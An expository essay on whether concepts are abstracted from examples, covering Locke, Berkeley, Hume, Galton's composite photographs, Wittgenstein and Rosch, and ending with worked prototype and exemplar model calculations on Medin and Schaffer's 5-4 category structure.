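# Concepts as blended memories: can meaning be abstracted from observed examples?

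## What does it mean to say that a concept is abstracted from examples?

Abstractionism is the view that people form general concepts, such as "dog" or "triangle", from particular experiences by keeping what those experiences have in common. The best-known version is John Locke's, from 1690. In 1879 the English scientist Francis Galton suggested a mechanism for it when he wrote that general impressions rest on "blended memories". Psychologists have since turned the idea into mathematical models and tested them on people. A similar question now arises about whether artificial neural networks, which also learn from examples, form concepts this way.

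A category is a set of things that someone treats as the same kind. A concept is whatever a mind or a machine holds that lets it recognise, think about or talk about a category. An instance is one particular thing or event that someone encounters, such as one dog on one afternoon.

Suppose a child has met exactly four dogs: a basenji (a breed that rarely barks), a Mexican hairless, a corgi with a docked tail, and a terrier that lost a leg. We can describe each dog by four yes-or-no properties, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

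| | Barks | Has fur | Has a tail | Has four legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basenji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mexican hairless | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corgi | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each dog's row is a feature vector, a list that describes an instance with one number for each property. A trace is the record that one experience leaves in the child's memory. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) assumes that every experience a person attends to leaves its own trace, so four meetings with the same terrier would leave four traces. A trace can be missing properties that the child never noticed or has forgotten.

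Laboratory studies use similar materials. Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024), in *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, showed people cartoon animals that varied in eight two-valued features, including foot shape and neck pattern. Hintzman calls the feature list a computational device and does not claim that it captures the structure of experience.

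Even in this toy case, "keeping what they have in common" is ambiguous. It could mean keeping only the properties that all four dogs share, but no column of the table has a 1 in every row, so the child would keep nothing. It could also mean keeping the properties that most of them have, which gives an animal that barks and has fur, a tail and four legs. This is an ordinary dog, but one the child has never met. It is closer to each of the four dogs than they are to one another, because it differs from each in one property, while any two of them differ in two.

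On either reading, abstraction discards information. Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, treats this selective discarding as the core of the process. To form the concept of a triangle, a learner keeps the three straight sides and ignores the sizes and angles of particular triangles. A discarded detail may turn out to matter later. Hampton also distinguishes a further step, in which the learner comes to assume that the instances really belong together. A physician may group several patients for convenience because they all have headaches, night sweats and poor appetite. The group becomes a type only when the physician supposes that the cases share a cause, and it could then include patients nobody has yet seen.

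### Where a concept comes from and what it consists of

Abstractionism is a claim about where concepts come from. In *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, Laurence and Margolis (2012) trace it from Locke through Thomas Reid to Bertrand Russell, and complain that its defenders mostly took abstraction for granted without explaining how it works.

The definitional view is instead about what a concept consists of. It holds that a concept is a set of conditions, each necessary and together sufficient for membership. The standard example is "bachelor", with the conditions "unmarried" and "man". Psychologists call this "the classical view", but writers sometimes also use "classical" for Locke's abstractionism, so readers easily confuse the two.

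It is possible to hold both that concepts are definitions and that they are abstracted from examples. On Locke's account, the learner drops what is peculiar to each person and keeps what is common to them all. What remains looks much like a list of necessary conditions for being human, though the procedure doesn't guarantee that only human beings will meet them. But a definition can also be acquired without abstraction. Plato thought that the intellect grasps the true forms of things, of which the senses show only imperfect copies. A teacher can also tell a pupil what a prime number is before the pupil has seen any examples. Hintzman, who uses the case of prime numbers, adds that this kind of learning depends on already knowing what some of the words mean, and takes learning from examples to be more basic.

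The four dogs illustrate the opposite combination. The child's "usual dog" comes entirely from experience, yet none of its four properties is necessary for being a dog, since each property is missing from one of the real dogs. An abstractionist about "dog" also does not have to be an abstractionist about everything. Hintzman supposes that people do not acquire the elementary properties from experience, and Laurence and Margolis argue that some general representations are very probably innate.

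Ludwig Wittgenstein separated the two ideas in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in the 1930s. He lists several sources of what he calls our "craving for generality". One is the belief that all games must share some property that justifies calling them games. Another is the belief that someone who has learned the word "leaf" from particular leaves has acquired a general picture of a leaf, which he compares to one of Galton's composite photographs. The first belief is about what unites the members of a category and the second is about what a learner acquires, so an argument against one may not refute the other. Many psychologists later agreed with him that the members need not share a property, but they kept the general picture, in the form of an average.

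### Why psychologists gave up the definitional view

The definitional view was attractive because it uses a single set of conditions to explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things, and what the word applies to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains, people learn the concept by putting the conditions together and sort things by checking each condition in turn, and the word applies to whatever meets them all. Early experimenters took this view for granted. In the 1956 experiments of Jerome Bruner and colleagues, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people had to discover rules such as "all red triangles".

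Nobody could state the conditions for most everyday words. Wittgenstein used games as his example in sections 65 to 69 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reprints with a commentary. Many games involve competition or winning and losing, but patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Similarities appear and disappear from one group of games to the next. Wittgenstein called these "family resemblances", after the way build, eye colour and gait overlap among relatives. He compared the concept to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs the whole length. He also anticipated the reply that having at least one of the shared properties is itself a shared property, and dismissed it as playing with words.

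People do still learn from examples. Wittgenstein suggested explaining what a game is by describing some games and adding, "This and similar things are called 'games'". Interpreters disagree about what positive theory he meant to put forward. *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts* (Al Zoubi, 2016) examines three readings: that overlapping similarities are why we use one word, that the word spread historically from case to case, and that similarity is only one of several relations involved. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wittgenstein meant that people impose a definition to suit their purpose when they use one, not that resemblance defines a category.

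Psychologists mostly worked with the first reading, because it suggested something they could count. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, described a family resemblance as a set of items of the form AB, BC, CD, DE, in which each item shares something with another but few or no elements are common to all. They linked this pattern to typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. One set of their instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, and that this has nothing to do with which you would rather own.

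Their first experiment used six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with twenty items in each, ranging from very good examples to very poor ones, such as chair and telephone for furniture. Each of 400 students received six items, one per category, and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, so twenty students described every item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added ones that plainly applied to an item but that nobody had listed for it. Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights, so a chair scores high if many other items of furniture share its attributes.

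In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Even these shared attributes were of little use as definitions, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread. Rosch and Mervis then compared the family-resemblance scores with typicality ratings from earlier research. The rank correlations, where 1 means that two orderings agree perfectly, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. They also took the logarithm of each weight, in case the raw counts exaggerated the importance of widespread attributes, but this made almost no difference.

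Comparing typical and atypical members in the same data may explain why the definitional view feels so right. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit, the figures were 16 and 0. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars and trucks will feel sure that vehicles have a lot in common. Rosch and Mervis reported that audiences kept insisting on this even when they could not name an attribute without a counterexample.

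These results count only indirectly against definitions. The students had ninety seconds to list whatever attributes came to mind, and a definition might depend on less obvious ones. The categories were also very broad. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the exercise with pictures of narrower categories, such as chairs, cars and lamps, they found many more attributes common to all members, and "dog" is presumably closer in breadth to "chair" than to "furniture". Typicality also appears in concepts that certainly have definitions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work in which people rated a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one. The objection to the definitional view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames it, is that the view does nothing to explain typicality, which is a weaker objection than saying the view is inconsistent with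 typicality.

Evidence about borderline cases is harder to reconcile with the view that concepts are sharp definitions. *Natural categories* (1978) reports an experiment in which thirty college students decided on two occasions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers the second time. A defender of the view can reply that people apply sharp definitions badly, but definitions applied so inconsistently would not explain much about how people sort things.

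### What memory keeps, and when it combines

Rosch and Mervis described the structure of categories and said that they were not offering a model of how people learn or process them. Rosch later repeated the warning and said people often missed it. So the typicality findings do not show what someone who knows about dogs has in memory.

It might still be a definition, perhaps one that the person cannot put into words. It might be a prototype, which is a single summary of the category, usually the average or the most common features of its members, like the bottom row of the table. Or it might be the instances themselves, each kept with its label. Psychologists call a remembered instance an exemplar when it serves as a standard for judging new ones. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026) point out in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* that prototype and exemplar theorists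 both think people classify a new item by its similarity to something in memory, but disagree about what is stored there.

The difference matters because a summary loses information that the instances preserve. A second child might have met three ordinary dogs and one that doesn't bark and has no fur, no tail and only three legs. Every column again averages 0.75, so the two children would have identical prototypes. But the four properties are always missing together in the second child's dogs and never in the first child's. A child who kept the instances could use this pattern, which the four averages don't record.

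A blend is a weighted sum of the features of several memories, and it could form either when experiences are stored or when they are recalled. With blending at encoding, experiences merge as they are stored, and only the combined record remains. If the first child now meets a fifth dog, one with a tail, the average for "has a tail" rises from 0.75 to 0.8, and the child needs to retain only the new average and the number of dogs so far. With blending at retrieval, all five traces stay separate until a cue, such as the word "dog" or the sight of an animal, retrieves them together, and the traces that match the cue best get the most weight. The resulting blend is temporary and depends on the cue, so seeing a hairless puppy would give more weight to the trace of the Mexican hairless. Hintzman proposes blending at retrieval. On his account, a person can describe a typical dog without having stored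 that description, so the description alone does not show when the blending happened.

A theorist can claim that people remember individual examples without claiming that they blend them. A person could classify a new animal by comparing it with each remembered dog and adding up the similarities, without combining the dogs' features into one picture.

Memory researchers make the same distinction between encoding and retrieval when they study how people connect separate events that overlap. Berens and Bird (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in generalizing configural relationships*, contrast linking similar information as it comes in with generalising "on-the-fly" at retrieval. Testing memory for the individual events is an imperfect way to tell the two apart. According to *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm*, people can generalise from separate memories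 on demand without losing any detail. But in the four studies reported in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization*, people who could draw inferences across events had surprisingly poor memory for some of those events, although better memory for them went with better inference.

### Sorting things and understanding words

Nearly all of this research asks people to sort things, which is a different task from understanding a word. Hampton describes the standard experiment in which a pigeon gets food for pecking a red key and none for pecking a yellow one. The pigeon then pecks keys in new shades, more often the closer they are to red. It can sort colours in a graded way without knowing what the word "red" means.

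Wittgenstein argues in the *Blue Book* against closing this gap with a mental picture. Suppose a person told to "choose a yellow ball from this bag" must first imagine something yellow and then look for a match. By the same reasoning, a person told to "imagine a yellow patch" would first have to imagine a yellow patch to understand the order, which is absurd. An image may well accompany understanding and may help the person find the ball, but understanding the word cannot always depend on having an image first.

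A model could predict perfectly which animals people will call dogs and still not explain what "dog" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a concept may have a prototype structure that explains how people sort things quickly and why some examples seem more typical than others, while something else determines what the word refers to. People who understand "dog" also understand the sentence "no dog has ever been in this room", even though it gives them no animal to sort.

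## Can a general idea be made out of particular ones?

John Locke thought that everything that exists is particular, so he had to explain how most words can be general. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he argued that a word becomes general by standing for a general idea, which the mind makes out of particular ones. *Abstraction, Inseparability, and Identity* (Baxter, 1997) quotes the central passage, where Locke says that children forming the idea of a human being "make nothing new, but only leave out" whatever is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary and Jane.

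### Locke's triangle

Locke admitted that some general ideas are hard to form. The general idea of a triangle can't be right-angled, because many triangles aren't, and for the same reason it can't be equilateral, isosceles or scalene. He wrote that it must be "all and none of these at once" and called it something imperfect that cannot exist.

The "none" follows from Locke's method. No particular shape is common to all triangles, so the learner drops every particular shape. The "all" is harder to explain, because Locke describes the idea as parts of several inconsistent ideas put together, which sounds more like combining features than leaving them out.

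Baxter reports that several commentators read Locke more mildly, as meaning only that people can attend to part of an idea. Someone looking at a piece of chalk can think about its whiteness and ignore its length and its place on the table, without having any contradictory idea in mind. Baxter rejects this reading because Locke writes of removing some parts of an idea and retaining others. Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in Their Signification*, suggests instead that Locke should have said the idea of a triangle is in itself neither equilateral nor isosceles nor scalene, but can represent triangles of all three kinds.

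In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley challenges Locke by inviting readers to search their own thoughts for an idea that fits Locke's description. He also mocks the suggestion that forming general ideas takes pains and skill. If it did, he says, two children could not chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had "tacked together numberless inconsistencies". Neither point is decisive, since other minds may differ from Berkeley's and people do many complicated things without noticing any effort.

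Berkeley's logical argument is stronger. Fields (2021), in *Berkeley on the Meaning of General Terms*, reconstructs it as assuming that an idea represents things by resembling them. The general idea of a triangle would then have to resemble both an equilateral triangle and a scalene one. If its sides are both equal and unequal, it is contradictory. If its sides have no definite proportions, nobody could perceive it, and it would not resemble either triangle in that respect. Berkeley held that even God could not make a triangle of either sort, and that nobody can conceive of what is impossible.

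Berkeley's objection depends on ideas being like pictures. Baxter points out that Berkeley assumed an idea of something triangular is itself triangular. A drawn triangle must have sides of some length, but a description need not mention length. "A figure with three straight sides" fits every triangle and involves no contradiction. Locke often writes as if his general ideas were descriptions of this kind, but he also held that ideas of shape resemble the shapes of bodies, so Berkeley had some basis for the pictorial reading. Berkeley also accepted the usual definition of a triangle, and denied only that the word must always call up one settled idea. A defender of Locke could reply that the definition then serves the same purpose as the abstract idea.

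### Particular ideas with a general use

Berkeley accepted that people have general ideas but denied that such ideas need a special, abstract content. A geometer showing how to cut a line in half draws a particular line, black and an inch long, and uses it to stand for all lines. In the same way, a general word is a sign for many particular ideas and may bring any one of them to mind. Berkeley thought that it often need not bring any to mind, because people mostly use words as they use letters in algebra, without stopping at each step to recall what the letter stands for.

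Berkeley explains how a proof about one triangle can hold for others. Suppose a geometer uses a diagram of a right-angled isosceles triangle to prove that its angles add up to two right angles. The proof doesn't rely on the right angle or the equal sides, so the same steps work for triangles that lack them. This is a good explanation, and it locates the generality in what the geometer does with the picture. But the geometer must be able to tell which features the proof uses. In a passage he added in a later edition, Berkeley concedes that one may "consider a figure merely as triangular" without attending to its particular angles and sides, which is very close to the milder reading of Locke.

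Drawing on the Scottish philosopher David Hume, Baxter argues that Locke's view faces a problem even on the milder reading. The triangularity of a particular triangle is not a separate part from its exact shape. If the two are the same thing, then thinking of one without the other would mean both thinking and not thinking of the same thing. Hume makes the same point about a line and its length in *Of abstract ideas*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He adds that sense impressions always have definite degrees, and that ideas copy impressions. Even a confused impression has definite degrees, because it is only faint or unsteady.

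Hume then needs to explain what people do when they attend to one aspect of a thing. In his example, someone who has seen only a globe of white marble can't separate its colour from its shape. After seeing a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, the same person notices two different resemblances. To consider the shape of the white globe is to think of the whole globe while keeping in mind its likeness to the black one. On this account, attending to an aspect of one thing depends on having met other things to compare it with.

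Hume treats general words similarly. The word "triangle" calls up one particular triangle with all its details, perhaps an equilateral one. It can't call up every triangle the person has met, so the others are "not really and in fact present to the mind, but only in power". The word also revives what he calls a custom, a readiness to produce the others when needed. If someone who has imagined an equilateral triangle says that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, this is true of that triangle, but scalene and isosceles triangles "immediately crowd in upon us" and reveal the mistake.

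The same image can therefore serve several words. An equilateral triangle an inch high will do for "figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle", because each word is linked to a different custom and so to different counterexamples. This gives Hume a partial answer to a problem that Tillas raises for both him and Berkeley. An image of an apple could stand for apples, fruit or everything edible, and the image alone doesn't determine which. On Hume's account, that depends on the history of the word.

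Hume's account therefore depends almost entirely on the custom, which he admitted he could not explain. He compared it to the way someone who knows a poem by heart can recall all of it from the first words. He also credited "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" with bringing ideas to mind when they are needed. On his account, past instances stay separate rather than blending, and come to mind one at a time.

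### Galton's photographs

Francis Galton thought that the instances do blend, and he demonstrated how with photographs. *Composite Portraits* describes hanging several portraits one behind another on a pair of pins, so that the eyes of all the faces fell in the same place. If a single portrait needed an exposure of eighty seconds and he had eight portraits, he exposed one photographic plate to each for ten seconds. An outline common to all eight faces came out at full strength, while a scar on one face would get an eighth of the exposure and practically vanish. Where the faces differed slightly, the outline spread into a band. Galton compared the band to shots scattered around a bull's-eye and used its width to measure how far the faces departed from their average.

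The plate thus records a blend in which every face has the same weight. Galton tested whether the order mattered by combining three portraits in all six orders, and judged at least four of the six results closely alike, even though he had exposed the later portraits for longer. An engraver copying a composite of three men for printing also accidentally produced an exact likeness of one of them, whom the engraver had never seen. Galton took this as proof that the composite contained all three.

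Galton's first subjects were men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery. The Director-General of Prisons had supplied the photographs, and Galton hoped to find criminal types in them. Ambrosio (2016), in *Composite Photographs and the Quest for Generality*, places this work within his larger programme of eugenics, which aimed to "improve" the British population by controlling who had children. The composites were better looking than the men. Galton concluded that they showed the man who is liable to fall into crime, rather than the criminal. He might also have concluded that if each face departs from the ordinary in its own way, averaging removes those departures, including the criminal features he had hoped to see.

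On 25 April 1879 Galton applied the method to the mind in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London. In *Generic Images* he began, "Our general impressions are founded upon blended memories." He used three magic lanterns to project portraits of two brothers and their sister onto one screen. He described the resulting face as neither male nor female, and more regular than any of the three. Around it the audience could see what *Composite Portraiture*, a reprint of the lecture, calls "ghosts" of men's and women's clothing. With more portraits, these would have been too faint to notice.

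The method works only if the members of the group cluster around a common centre, so that middling features are much more frequent than extreme ones. Galton warned that combining portraits from a mixed group gives a "monstrous and meaningless" result.

Galton also relied on this condition in his reply to Sir William Hamilton, a Scottish philosopher who denied that anyone can form an idea that matches the word "man". The class includes the tall and the short, the fat and the thin, so the idea would have to represent "all and none of these", which Hamilton thought absurd. Karl Pearson, Galton's protégé, reprints the reply in his *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton concedes that if "man" covers men, women and children, the composite will be a blur that a child might have daubed with a paintbrush. But he says a composite of adult men of one race should give a good generic portrait. Pearson thought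 that this demolished a philosophical dogma, though he also recorded a friend's warning against missing the point at issue.

The friend had reason to worry, because a composite is still a particular picture, with a definite shade at every point and a blur of definite width. For example, suppose three triangles share a base 6 units long. One is equilateral, with its top corner about 5.2 units above the middle of the base. Another is isosceles, with its top corner 4 units above the middle. The third has a right angle at the left end of the base and is 2.8 units high. The average position of the top corner is 4 units above the base and 2 units in from its left end. Joining that point to the base gives a scalene triangle with sides of 6, about 4.5 and about 5.7. Superimposing the drawings, as Galton did, gives a dark base with three faint corners above it, which isn't a triangle.

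Neither result is Locke's triangle, and Berkeley could accept both. He would say that each is another particular thing, which becomes general only when someone uses it to stand for the rest. But the photographs do show that a physical process can turn many particulars into a single record that brings out their common features. Hamilton's argument gives no reason to think that a brain could not do the same.

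Galton did not think the brain blended memories well. In the composite photographs, the many ordinary faces swamp the odd one, but he said in a passage that Pearson also reprints that this does not happen in memory, so people give far too much weight to "what is strange and marvellous". He concluded that general impressions should never be trusted. Four years later, in *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883), he answered critics who said that a so-called generalisation is often just one striking case that has come to represent the others. He replied that he had met exactly the same difficulty with the composites, for instance when one portrait had sharp outlines. The two remarks are consistent if memories can have unequal weights in a blend. As one memory's weight grows, the blend comes to look like that memory alone, and Galton's theory approaches Berkeley's, in which a single instance stands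 for its kind.

### Blending in storage or in recall

A photographic plate blends faces as it records them, so after eight exposures nobody can recover the separate faces. As Galton insisted, the plate preserves more than an average, because the blur records how much the faces vary. But like the averages in the table of dogs, the plate does not record which features occurred together.

The biologist T. H. Huxley used the comparison this way in *Hume* (1879). He imagined six sitters, each photographed on the same plate for a sixth of the usual time. The features the faces shared would come out strongly, and the rest would stay vague. He thought many similar experiences leave an idea of this kind, which he called generic, and Galton took the word from him.

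Galton's remarks about the brain suggest instead that memories are blended at retrieval. In the 1879 lecture, he said that an experience excites a group of brain elements and leaves the group "tender", so that it is easily excited again. A blended memory results "whenever a single cause throws different groups of brain elements simultaneously into excitement". The groups are separate until then, so a better model than a photographic plate would be a drawer of separate portraits from which someone makes a new composite on each occasion.

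Galton hinted at this idea, and the German biologist Richard Semon developed it into a theory in the early twentieth century. He proposed that every experience, even a repeated one, leaves its own trace in memory, and he coined the word "engram" for such a trace. In his theory, when a cue revives several similar traces together, they combine like voices singing in unison. He called this "homophony", and Hintzman returned to the idea in his 1986 model of memory.

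Whether experiences are blended when they are stored or when they are recalled affects how many concepts they can support. Galton could have made one composite of the murderers and another of the robbers from the eight original portraits, but not from the finished plate. Hume's observation that a single triangle can serve for "figure" or "triangle" similarly requires that we can regroup the same instances under different words.

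The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the composite photograph to explain what a predicate means. Ambrosio quotes his example from 1895. To judge that someone is dishonest, Peirce calls up a kind of composite photograph of every dishonest person he has met or read about. To assert anything, he also needs something that points to the individual, such as a name, and an act ("down goes the stamp of RASCAL") that applies the general idea to that individual.

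In 1901 Peirce extended the comparison to the perception of single objects. When he looks at an inkstand and moves his head, the different views merge into what he calls a generalised percept. The claim that there is an inkstand on the table is then a hypothesis he can test, and the inkstand keeps appearing whether or not he wants it to. Ambrosio thinks the main difference between the two men is that Galton wanted the camera's precision to make up for the weakness of human judgment, while Peirce thought people could generalise reliably, though not infallibly, by exercising judgment.

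### The circularity objection

Peirce's composite contains only dishonest people. Someone must have decided who belonged in it, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without already having the concept of dishonesty. Tillas sets out the same difficulty for Locke's account of "white":

1. A learner acquires the concept "white" by comparing experiences of white things, such as chalk and snow, and keeping what they share.
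2. To compare these experiences, the learner must first pick them out from all the others, such as experiences of coal and grass.
3. The obvious way to pick them out is by their being white.
4. But picking things out as white seems to require the concept "white", which the comparison was supposed to provide.

The same difficulty arises even if someone gives the learner the right examples. Chalk and snow are both white, but they are also both solid and inanimate. The learner has to keep the whiteness and drop the rest, which seems to require already being able to single out whiteness.

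Berkeley and Hume do without abstract ideas but, as Tillas says, both still assume some standard of sameness that they do not explain. In Berkeley's example, a line one inch long stands for all other lines "of the same sort". Hume says that speakers give several objects one name after finding a resemblance among them.

The two choices are easy to see in Galton's method. He chose whose portraits to combine, and he insisted that the group be uniform. He also chose which parts of the faces corresponded. He lined them up by the eyes, but he described another device that could line them up by the nose, the ear or the hand. The process was mechanical only after he had made both choices.

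The last step in the objection is the weakest. Litmus paper separates acids from alkalis without having a concept of acid. The pigeon that pecks more at reddish keys also responds selectively to a colour, whether or not it has a concept of red. A learner could group white things because they affect it similarly, and acquire the concept of white afterwards. An objector would then have to ask instead where the selective response comes from.

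Animals may be born with a tendency to find some things alike. Hume observes in a footnote that blue resembles green more than it resembles scarlet, even though these are simple colours and blue and green share no separable ingredient. If he is right, a learner can respond to a likeness without first finding a common part. This helps against the circularity objection, but it also counts against Locke's recipe, since blue and green have no common part to keep.

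Tillas describes a mechanism that relies on built-in matching. When the learner attends to something new, a scan compares it with stored memories, first requiring a very close match and then relaxing the standard in steps. If nothing matches, the learner stores the new record separately. If an old memory matches, it directs attention to the features the learner noticed the first time, and the new record goes into the same mental folder. Once a folder holds enough records and they are varied enough, a further process keeps the features that occur in a large enough proportion of them. The similarities are just the features that recur most often, and the learner never consults a concept of similarity to find them.

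This breaks the circle, but something must still determine which features the scan compares and how close a match it requires. If the standard is too strict, every dog gets its own folder, and if it is too loose, cats go in with the dogs. A single measure of overall similarity is also not enough. Hume's white globe differs from the black globe only in colour and from the white cube only in shape. If each difference counts equally, the white globe is equally similar to both, so similarity alone can't determine whether the learner should form the concept "globe" or the concept "white".

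Other people can help by supplying labels. A child who hears adults call both marble globes "globe" has a reason to group them by shape. A child who hears chalk, snow and milk called "white" can group them under that word before knowing what they have in common. Varied examples also rule out other interpretations. Milk, for instance, shows that "white" doesn't mean "solid". Food can serve the same purpose as labels, as it did for the pigeon.

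Labels have limits, though. A child must hear "white" from a parent and from a stranger as the same word, although the sounds differ, so labelling already depends on some unlearned similarity among sounds. People who share a word also don't always share examples. Fields discusses a case in which Maya has ideas only of equilateral and right-angled triangles, and Grace only of scalene and obtuse ones. If they nevertheless mean the same thing by "triangle", it is not because of the examples in their heads. Labels also explain how a concept passes from one person to another, but not how the first person to use the word came to group things that way.

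If people are born able to detect certain colours, edges and movements, the process could start from these basic features. They could then form the concept "dog" from combinations of features that keep occurring together, without already having that concept. Locke could accept this, because he thought that complex ideas are built from simple ones. But "white", the example Tillas uses to state the objection, would probably have to be unlearned too, or at least the ability to detect it would.

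How large the stock must be is harder to settle. "Has a tail" was one of the four properties in the table of dogs, but tails vary widely, so "tail" is also a category that someone has to learn. The features of a tail may have to be learned too, and so on until the analysis reaches features that nobody learns. Cameron Buckner uses neural networks to defend Locke, but philosophers have raised a similar regress objection against those networks. At the opposite extreme, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every concept a single word can express is innate, which, as Tillas points out, would include the concepts of broccoli and carburettors.

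So abstraction can't be the source of all generality, but it can still produce most of people's concepts if the unlearned part is small. This is easiest to believe for concepts like dog and tree, whose instances look alike. Tillas tries to extend the account to other concepts by including inner states among the features that instances share. Instances of danger share fear, and instances of negation share a mismatch between what someone expected and what they found. For democracy, he proposes that the learner abstracts from words instead of scenes, which works only for someone who already understands a good deal of language.

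## How do prototype and exemplar models work, and where do they disagree?

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists built mathematical models to explain how a person who has seen some labelled members of two categories decides where a new item belongs. These models set aside the circularity objection by assuming that the learner can already detect certain features and that someone labels each example.

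A prototype model compares a new item with each category's average. An exemplar model compares it with every stored member of each category and adds up the similarities. In *Models of Categorization*, Wills divides such models into five components: a description of the input, attention, what the person has stored, a way of weighing evidence, and a decision rule.

### From distance to decision

*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposed the context model, the exemplar model that most later work builds on. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (1986) extended it to features that vary by degrees. Its formulas also work for a prototype model if an average replaces the stored members.

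The calculation begins with the distance between the new item, x, and something in memory, y:

d(x, y) = c × (w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …)

Each term is the difference between x and y on one feature, multiplied by an attention weight, w. The weights add up to 1, so a person who attends more to barking must attend less to something else. The number c, called sensitivity, sets how fast a memory's influence falls as the memory becomes less similar to the new item.

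The next formula turns distance into similarity:

s(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. An exact match has a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. Each unit of distance multiplies the similarity by about 0.37, so similarity falls steeply at first and then levels off towards zero.

The choice rule then gives the probability that the person will put x in category A:

P(A) = b × S(A) / (b × S(A) + (1 − b) × S(B))

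S(A) is the evidence for category A. In the prototype model it is x's similarity to A's prototype, and in the exemplar model it is the sum of x's similarities to all stored members of A. The bias towards answering "A" is b, which has no effect at 0.5.

Researchers sometimes adjust these formulas. They can use straight-line distance, which suits features that people find hard to attend to separately, such as a colour's brightness and saturation. They can also square the distance before taking the exponential, so that similarity falls along a bell curve. *Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) added a guessing rate, the proportion of trials on which a person answers at random.

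With yes-or-no features, the formulas reduce to Medin and Schaffer's original rule. Each feature has a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the similarity when two items differ on that feature. If the number is 0.5 for color and 0.2 for shape, a yellow circle and a blue triangle have a similarity of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Attending more to a feature lowers its number, so a mismatch reduces the similarity more. If four features get equal attention and c is about 4.8, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.3. The examples below use this value, with no bias.

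The context model allows for imperfect memory. Someone who suspects that all the red cards belong in category A may store almost nothing about shape, so the number for shape will be close to 1. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting similarly, as a rise in all the numbers. They deny only that general facts about categories influence this kind of judgment, not that people know such facts.

People also don't need to add up similarities to follow the choice rule. Suppose a new item brings one memory to mind, with a probability proportional to that memory's similarity to the item, and the person answers with the memory's label. Their answers will then follow the rule. Because the memories' features never merge, the context model is closer to Hume's account than to Galton's.

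### The "5-4" structure by hand

Medin and Schaffer designed a pair of categories for which the two models make opposite predictions. Category A has five members (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111) and category B has four (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). If the digits stand for colour, shape, size and number, 1110 might be a card with two large red triangles, and 1010 a card with two large red circles. Psychologists have used this "5-4" structure ever since, and Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms reanalysed thirty data sets from it in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*.

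In each position, most members of A have a 1, so A's prototype is 1111. B's prototype is 0000 if we count the tie between ones and zeros in its second position as a 0. The card 1110 differs from A's prototype in one feature and 1010 differs in two, so 1110 looks like the better member of A.

The exemplar model needs the similarity of each card to all nine stored cards, including itself.

| Stored card | Mismatches with 1110 | Similarity to 1110 | Mismatches with 1010 | Similarity to 1010 |
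|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| A: 1010 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| A: 1011 | 2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.3 |
| A: 1101 | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| A: 0111 | 2 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.027 |
| Sum for A | | 1.57 | | 1.654 |
| B: 1100 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| B: 0110 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 |
| B: 0001 | 4 | 0.008 | 3 | 0.027 |
| B: 0000 | 3 | 0.027 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Sum for B | | 0.635 | | 0.297 |

The probability of answering "A" is 1.57 / (1.57 + 0.635), or about 0.71, for 1110. For 1010 it is 1.654 / (1.654 + 0.297), or about 0.85.

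The prototype model reverses this order. The card 1110 has one mismatch with 1111 and three with 0000, which gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.027), or about 0.92. The card 1010 has two mismatches with each prototype, so its probability is 0.50. Using the true averages as prototypes, such as 0.8 for the first feature of A, changes the probabilities to about 0.74 and 0.69 but keeps the same order.

The models disagree because of the cards' close neighbours, which are the cards that differ from them in a single feature. Card 1110 has two close neighbours in B and only one in A, while card 1010 has two in A and none in B.

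No choice of attention weights can make the prototype model predict an advantage for 1010. The two cards differ only in the second feature, where a 1 is evidence for A, so 1010 can at best tie, and only if the person ignores that feature completely. The exemplar model can predict either order. With equal attention to all four features, 1010 comes out ahead as long as the similarity number is below about 0.83. Above that the order reverses, but the two probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point.

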